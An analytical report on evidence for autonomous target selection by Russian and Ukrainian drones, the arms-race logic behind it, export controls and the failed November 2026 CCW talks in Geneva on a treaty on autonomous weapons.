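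Some of this evidence comes from drones other than the one that killed the three people. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of that drone. Its reporters saw two others that had failed to explode. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that the computer from the drone used in the attack was readable, but their statement is the only evidence for this.

The rest is inference, though some of it is strong. The drone had no antenna, so a pilot can't have steered it by radio. It may have used its terrain pictures to fly to a fixed point, as a cruise missile does, or it may have searched for a propane tank. We can't tell which from the impact, because the drone hit a wall first.

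The computer isn't conclusive evidence of autonomous target selection either. Bondar called it "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI, but her report describes the same model in the Vector, a German-made reconnaissance drone that Ukraine flies and whose maker insists on keeping people in charge of decisions. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) lists it in several other Russian weapons, including a version of the Shahed with a camera. The main evidence for autonomous target selection is therefore the recognition code, which only the Ukrainian side is known to have examined.

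The investigators, who were Ukrainian officials and experts, may well be right, and the drones that reporters saw fit their account. But no neutral laboratory has published an examination of the software. Some coverage still presented the claim as fact, as in the headline of Ruberry (2026), *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*.

Russia's government does not appear to have answered the report. Russian media had already covered the drones without denying the claims about them. Five days before the strike, Life.ru, which receives state funding, published *Без связи и контроля извне* (2026) ("Without communication or outside control"), which presented a Molniya with no antenna as an achievement of Russian industry. In September, Lenta.ru's *На Украине рассказали об умных ударах российских «Молний» с ИИ* (2026) reported that Molniyas use AI to find and hit targets. Neither article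 is independent confirmation, because both repeat the Ukrainian government adviser Serhiy Beskrestnov.

If the Ukrainian account is correct, the Molniya was an autonomous weapon, but its choice was narrow because people had already picked the petrol station and the kinds of object to look for. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". The drone failed to get around a building on its way to a civilian site that its operators had chosen, so the three deaths don't seem to have come from software mistaking people for a target.

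### The Hornet and other claims

Ukraine has made similar claims about its own weapons, with less evidence. The oldest claim is about a test near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, in which ten drones reportedly cut their radio links, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the story to a single drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and notes that Kyiv has not confirmed it. Bondar, who interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers, wrote in March 2025 that autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. She could have missed a small secret test, but one developer's account is weak evidence that it took place.

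Fedorov is a better source, since he ran the defence ministry until July 2026. Shortly after his dismissal, he told The New York Times that Ukraine had tested, in strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea, a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports that the drone had not gone into mass production. Fedorov is not neutral, since he campaigns for robot warfare and named this weapon among the technologies he might work on in the private sector.

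The Hornet matters more because Ukraine uses it in large numbers. Ukrainian units use this loitering munition against Russian supply routes. It is made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company owned by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defence source for the use of more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and for a range of more than 200 km.

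Sources differ on what the Hornet's software does. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that the drone recognises military targets and can steer itself into them after its operator loses contact. That could be ordinary terminal guidance with some help in spotting targets. George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believes that the Hornet's partial AI guidance also lets it select its own target (*How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, France 24, reprinted by Modern Ghana). Rozouvan similarly describes "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement".

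If people mark the targets, the Hornet is a longer-ranged version of what Ukraine was already buying in 2024, but if the software often picks them, Ukraine may have used thousands of autonomous weapons in a single summer. The drone may well be able to do both, in which case knowing its capabilities would not tell us how often units let the software pick targets.

Outsiders have little evidence about Hornet attacks made without a working link. The maker doesn't publish even general specifications, so Militarnyi's *American Hornet* had to rely on media reports and Russian studies of the debris. Videos add little because analysts recognise Hornet footage by the operator's display, which shows that the drone had a working link for at least part of the flight. Attacks made without a link are the least likely to be recorded.

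Small Wars Journal likewise notes that any autonomous weapon without a data link may leave no operator logs or video to examine. The Molniyas were unusually easy to study because some failed to explode and at least one had a readable computer. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software so that Russia can't copy it, which also makes it harder for anyone to check what a captured drone was programmed to find. Russia could start encrypting its drone software too.

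Most observers still think that widespread use lies ahead. In June 2025 Barros's own institute, the Institute for the Study of War, judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with machine learning generally needed an operator to identify the target. In September 2026 the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, but that it was plausible that hundreds or thousands of them would operate at once within a few years.

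Beskrestnov gave a more alarming account three days before the petrol station strike, reporting that Russia was already using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). But his report covered only one city, and Militarnyi was still describing the attacks there as tests in November. McAuliffe is probably right about the front as a whole, where pilots still choose most targets. The main reason for doubt is the Hornet, the only weapon in large-scale use that may already be selecting targets without a pilot.

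## Arms racing and attempts at restriction, up to November 2026

Both armies now fly drones with some onboard AI, and no treaty limits how far they can develop it. The main forum for negotiating such a treaty is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN agreement through which 128 states can restrict particular weapons. In November 2026 its members failed to agree even to start negotiations.

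### Why neither army holds back

Suppose each army can either keep pilots in control of all its drones or add autonomy. The scores in the table are made up. Ukraine's score comes first and Russia's second, and higher is better.

| | Russia keeps pilots | Russia adds autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine keeps pilots | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Ukraine adds autonomy | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Russia keeps its pilots, Ukraine does better by adding autonomy (4 rather than 3), because its drones can fly through jamming while Russia's can't. If Russia adds autonomy, Ukraine does better by following (2 rather than 1), because otherwise only Russian drones would get through. Russia faces the same choice. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both add autonomy and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept their pilots.

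The table covers a single choice, but real armies face that choice again every day. Restraint can then be worthwhile if each army expects the other to answer cheating by giving up restraint for good. An army that cheats scores 4 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. The weight an army gives to the next round relative to the present one is *d*, between 0 and 1. Restraint is worthwhile if 3 ≥ 4(1 − *d*) + 2*d*, so *d* must be at least 0.5. If the enemy takes three rounds to notice the cheating, *d* must be about 0.8. An army fighting for survival probably cares less about the future than that, and a change of software is hard to notice. Russia and Ukraine have kept up prisoner exchanges throughout the war, but cheating is easier to notice in an exchange because each side can count the people it gets back.

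The scores also leave out the risk that an autonomous drone kills its own side's soldiers. Both armies drive Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone could mistake one side's for the other's. If this risk lowers an army's score by more than one point, keeping pilots becomes the better choice whatever the enemy does. The risk is much smaller far from friendly troops, which may be why the better-supported reports of autonomous attacks come from a Ukrainian city, Russian supply routes and occupied Crimea rather than the trenches. Civilians in those places are still in danger, but they are mostly people whom the attacking army has less reason to protect.

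Finally, the table has only two players. Both armies depend on foreign parts, so outside suppliers could change the scores by withholding them.

### How many drones each side makes

Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and Zagorodnyuk puts its 2025 output at about four million. President Vladimir Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made more than 1.5 million in 2024. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in January 2026 that Russia was building about 400 Shahed-type drones a day, which would be nearly 150,000 a year.

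None of these figures comes from a neutral source. Putin had an interest in showing that Russian industry was keeping up, and Ukraine cites estimates of Russian output when it asks for air defences. The totals also mix small quadcopters with long-range weapons. They are very little help in measuring autonomy, since only a tiny share of Ukraine's 2024 drones had AI guidance.

### Does the drone war show that AI can't be governed?

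*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a working paper, sets out five conditions under which sensible individual choices lead to a bad result for everyone. There are several independent actors, and each one's choice harms the others. Each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, all would be better off if all held back, and nobody can enforce an agreement to do so.

Dasdan finds all five in the race to build advanced AI and uses the drone war as evidence. Russia and Ukraine went from dozens of drones to thousands a month within two years, despite years of international talks about weapons. Dasdan argues that if governance failed for piloted drones, which inspectors can at least see and count, it will fail "more decisively" for autonomous ones, and that AI used throughout a military will be harder still to control.

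Drone numbers did grow, and "thousands" understates the scale. Ukraine was already losing about 10,000 drones a month in spring 2023, and Dasdan cites a forecast of 4.5 million Ukrainian drones in 2025, or 375,000 a month. But no treaty limited piloted drones, and the CCW's pre-war talks were about autonomous weapons. The build-up therefore shows how fast a useful weapon spreads when nobody has restricted it, rather than how an agreed restriction fails.

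It's also doubtful that both armies would have been better off without drones. Ukraine was short of shells and infantry, and drones made up for some of the shortage, so it may well prefer a war in which both sides have drones to one in which neither does. If so, there was never a deal that would have benefited both sides. That makes agreement even less likely, but for a different reason from Dasdan's, because better enforcement can't make a side want a deal that leaves it worse off.

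Dasdan also compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and rates it harder to control on all eight of the paper's measures. One of these is the lack of substitutes, which may be true of AI in general but is less true of autonomous weapons. An army that gave up autonomy could still use fibre-optic drones to counter jamming, though they are an imperfect substitute.

### Restricting the supply of parts

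DJI suspended sales to Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but its quadcopters kept reaching the front through resellers and volunteers. Nvidia stopped selling to Russia the same year, but its Jetson computers still ended up in Russian Molniya drones through resale.

Export controls can raise prices even when goods still get through. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found in 2025 that the prices Russia paid China for export-controlled goods rose by nearly 90% between 2021 and 2024, while the prices other countries paid for the same goods rose by only about 10%. But even doubling the price of a small computer would add little to Russia's costs. If resellers charged $600 for a $300 computer, equipping 10,000 drones would cost Russia an extra $3 million, roughly the price of eight Javelin missiles.

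Delay might matter more, because an army that loses its usual computer has to find another and adapt its software while the enemy's jammers and disguises keep changing. But the delay is unlikely to be long. Ukraine's cheapest guidance modules cost less than a Jetson, so basic terminal guidance evidently doesn't need such a powerful computer, and Chinese chips are another option.

China has far more leverage than any single company, because both armies rely on Chinese motors, cameras and batteries. It has tightened its export rules on drones and drone parts since 2023. A complete cut-off would probably reduce drone production on both sides, at least for a while, but the Chinese government has shown little wish to weaken Russia. Export controls are still worth keeping because they make parts more expensive and harder to get, but they probably can't stop either army from adding autonomy to its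 drones.

### Spread to other armies and armed groups

Drone designs have spread between countries. Iran supplied the Shahed drone to Russia, which now builds its own version. In late 2025 the US military deployed a cheap attack drone that an American company had modelled on the Shahed.

Rebels in Myanmar, jihadists in the Sahel and Mexican drug cartels also use small attack drones. It's hard to say how much of this they learned from Ukraine, because Islamic State was dropping grenades from quadcopters in Iraq years before the full-scale invasion, and the parts are sold openly. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), the UN attributes 80% of this year's civilian deaths in Sudan to drones. People were still controlling those drones, so the figure is evidence of the harm piloted drones can do rather than autonomous ones.

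Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that autonomous weapons would spread too, because some are "easy to purchase or even to create". She is partly right, since commercial camera drones can commonly follow an object that a person has marked. Telling a camouflaged tank from a decoy is much harder and takes labelled battlefield footage, which Ukraine has and most armed groups don't, though a group that doesn't care whom it kills doesn't need recognition that accurate.

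### Why a rule is hard to write and to check

A drone with terminal guidance becomes an autonomous weapon if its developers add a program that also picks the target. A software update could make this change on thousands of drones without altering anything an inspector could see. The Hornet may already be able to work either way, with a human picking the target or the drone picking it.

Drones are harder to inspect than nuclear programs, where inspectors can look for enrichment plants and measure uranium. Checking a drone would mean reading its targeting code, and Dasdan points out that armies won't share code that might reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Even an honest inspection would only be valid until the next software update.

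Some physical evidence exists, such as the missing antennas on the Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia. A treaty could require every attack drone to have a control link and to keep a record of who marked the target. Neither requirement would be fully reliable, because jamming can cut the link and an explosion can destroy the record unless the drone has already transmitted it. These rules would probably work better on manufacturers in peacetime than on armies during a war.

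Many laws of war have no inspectors. The CCW banned blinding lasers in 1995 without a verification system, and armies seem largely to have complied. But blinding lasers were never nearly as useful as drones, so they were easier to give up.

Russia says that states must agree on what "artificial intelligence" means before they discuss further regulation. Oleg Postnikov, who heads the foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, made this argument in the Interfax interview *Олег Постников: не стоит сгущать краски в оценке военного ИИ* (2026) ("Oleg Postnikov: no need to exaggerate the dangers of military AI"). This is a weak reason for delay, because a treaty on autonomous weapons doesn't need a definition of AI. A weapon can select targets using a simple sensor and no AI. In the same interview, Postnikov praised a September 2026 expert report for containing the first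 working definition of lethal autonomous weapons.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. From 2023 its expert group had a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging whether the instrument would be binding. By September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the group's draft as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). But NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian representatives removed provisions on ethics and oversight from the text.

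The next step was a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference launch negotiations on a binding treaty, to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign also gives a figure of 130. The CCW has fewer members than that, so the figure must include some states that had no vote in Geneva.

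*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and much of his account concerns closed meetings, but news agencies describe the same outcome. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, and that the other delegations got around this by talking informally. The United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

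A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, a slower timetable than the seven states wanted. By Thursday evening, opponents had put all the plan's main provisions in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft no longer specified that the instrument would be binding, but it still contained the word "negotiate" and the phrase "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

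The members adopted that version about an hour later. They will "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", which could be a treaty or a set of optional guidelines. An expert group will report back in 2028.

Switzerland, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The agreed wording is slightly stronger than in 2023, when states agreed only to work on "elements" of an instrument. But every member keeps its veto, so Russia can do the same in 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing The Guardian, notes that the CCW has passed no new laws regulating weapons in 30 years.

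### What Russia, the United States and Ukraine want

Postnikov told Interfax that Russia saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions because international humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons. He cited the duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. He also suggested that most of the states demanding an immediate ban have no serious programmes of their own. The Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty reported that Konstantin Vorontsov, another foreign ministry official, repeated on the opening day that no further limits were needed.

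Existing law covers these weapons. If Russia deliberately sent a drone to attack a civilian petrol station, the attack was illegal whether or not a pilot steered it. But Article 36 leaves each state to review its own weapons and doesn't require it to publish the results, so other states can't tell whether Russia has checked what its software will attack.

The United States and Israel also argue that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by The Moscow Times, *U.S. and Russia to Oppose Talks on Limiting Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Kitson (2026), in *Russia, US reject a ban on autonomous AI weapons*, reports that Postnikov has described the American position as stricter than Russia's, though Postnikov has an obvious interest in not looking isolated. EU diplomats said Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Russia did most of the visible blocking,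 so we can't tell whether the United States would have used its own veto.

Ukraine has called for rules on AI weapons while developing them. At the UN General Assembly in September 2025, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said the world urgently needed rules on AI in weapons, and compared the task to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. He also said Ukraine had no choice but to build drones to defend itself. Since then Fedorov has spoken of testing a drone that picks its own targets in Crimea.

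These positions are compatible if the rules bind Russia too. Ukraine is fighting off an invasion by a larger country, it is short of soldiers, and Russian troops hunt its drone pilots. If Ukraine alone gave up autonomous weapons, it would get its worst outcome in the payoff table, because Russia could still use them.

Campaigners reply that the laws of war have always bound the country under attack as well as the attacker. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses "a moral red line" and that better technology can't change this. Her objection would still apply if software made fewer mistakes than an exhausted pilot and Ukraine could argue that using it saved civilian lives. Campaigners add that weapons developed for a just cause will spread beyond the army that developed them.

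A narrower treaty might hinder Ukraine less than this argument suggests. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that humans can't adequately understand, predict or control. His ban would probably still allow software that intercepts an incoming Shahed or guides a drone in its final approach to a tank that a pilot has marked. A drone that picks out trucks on a supply road by itself is a harder case, because trucks have drivers. The ban would cover weapons that target people "by design or in practice", so Ukraine would have good reason to ask what "in practice" means before signing.

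Løvold thinks states wanting a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of a ban on anti-personnel mines did this in 1997, after the CCW had agreed only on partial limits, and more than 160 states eventually joined their treaty. Since 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left it, citing the threat from Russia, which borders all five and never joined. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a state at war leave until the war ends. These withdrawals are better evidence for Dasdan's pessimism than the drone build-up is, because these states had accepted a restriction and then dropped it under threat. But the five had kept to the ban for years and destroyed their stockpiles, and nearly all the other members have stayed. If Russia refused to join a treaty on autonomous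 weapons, members that border Russia would probably come under the same pressure to leave.
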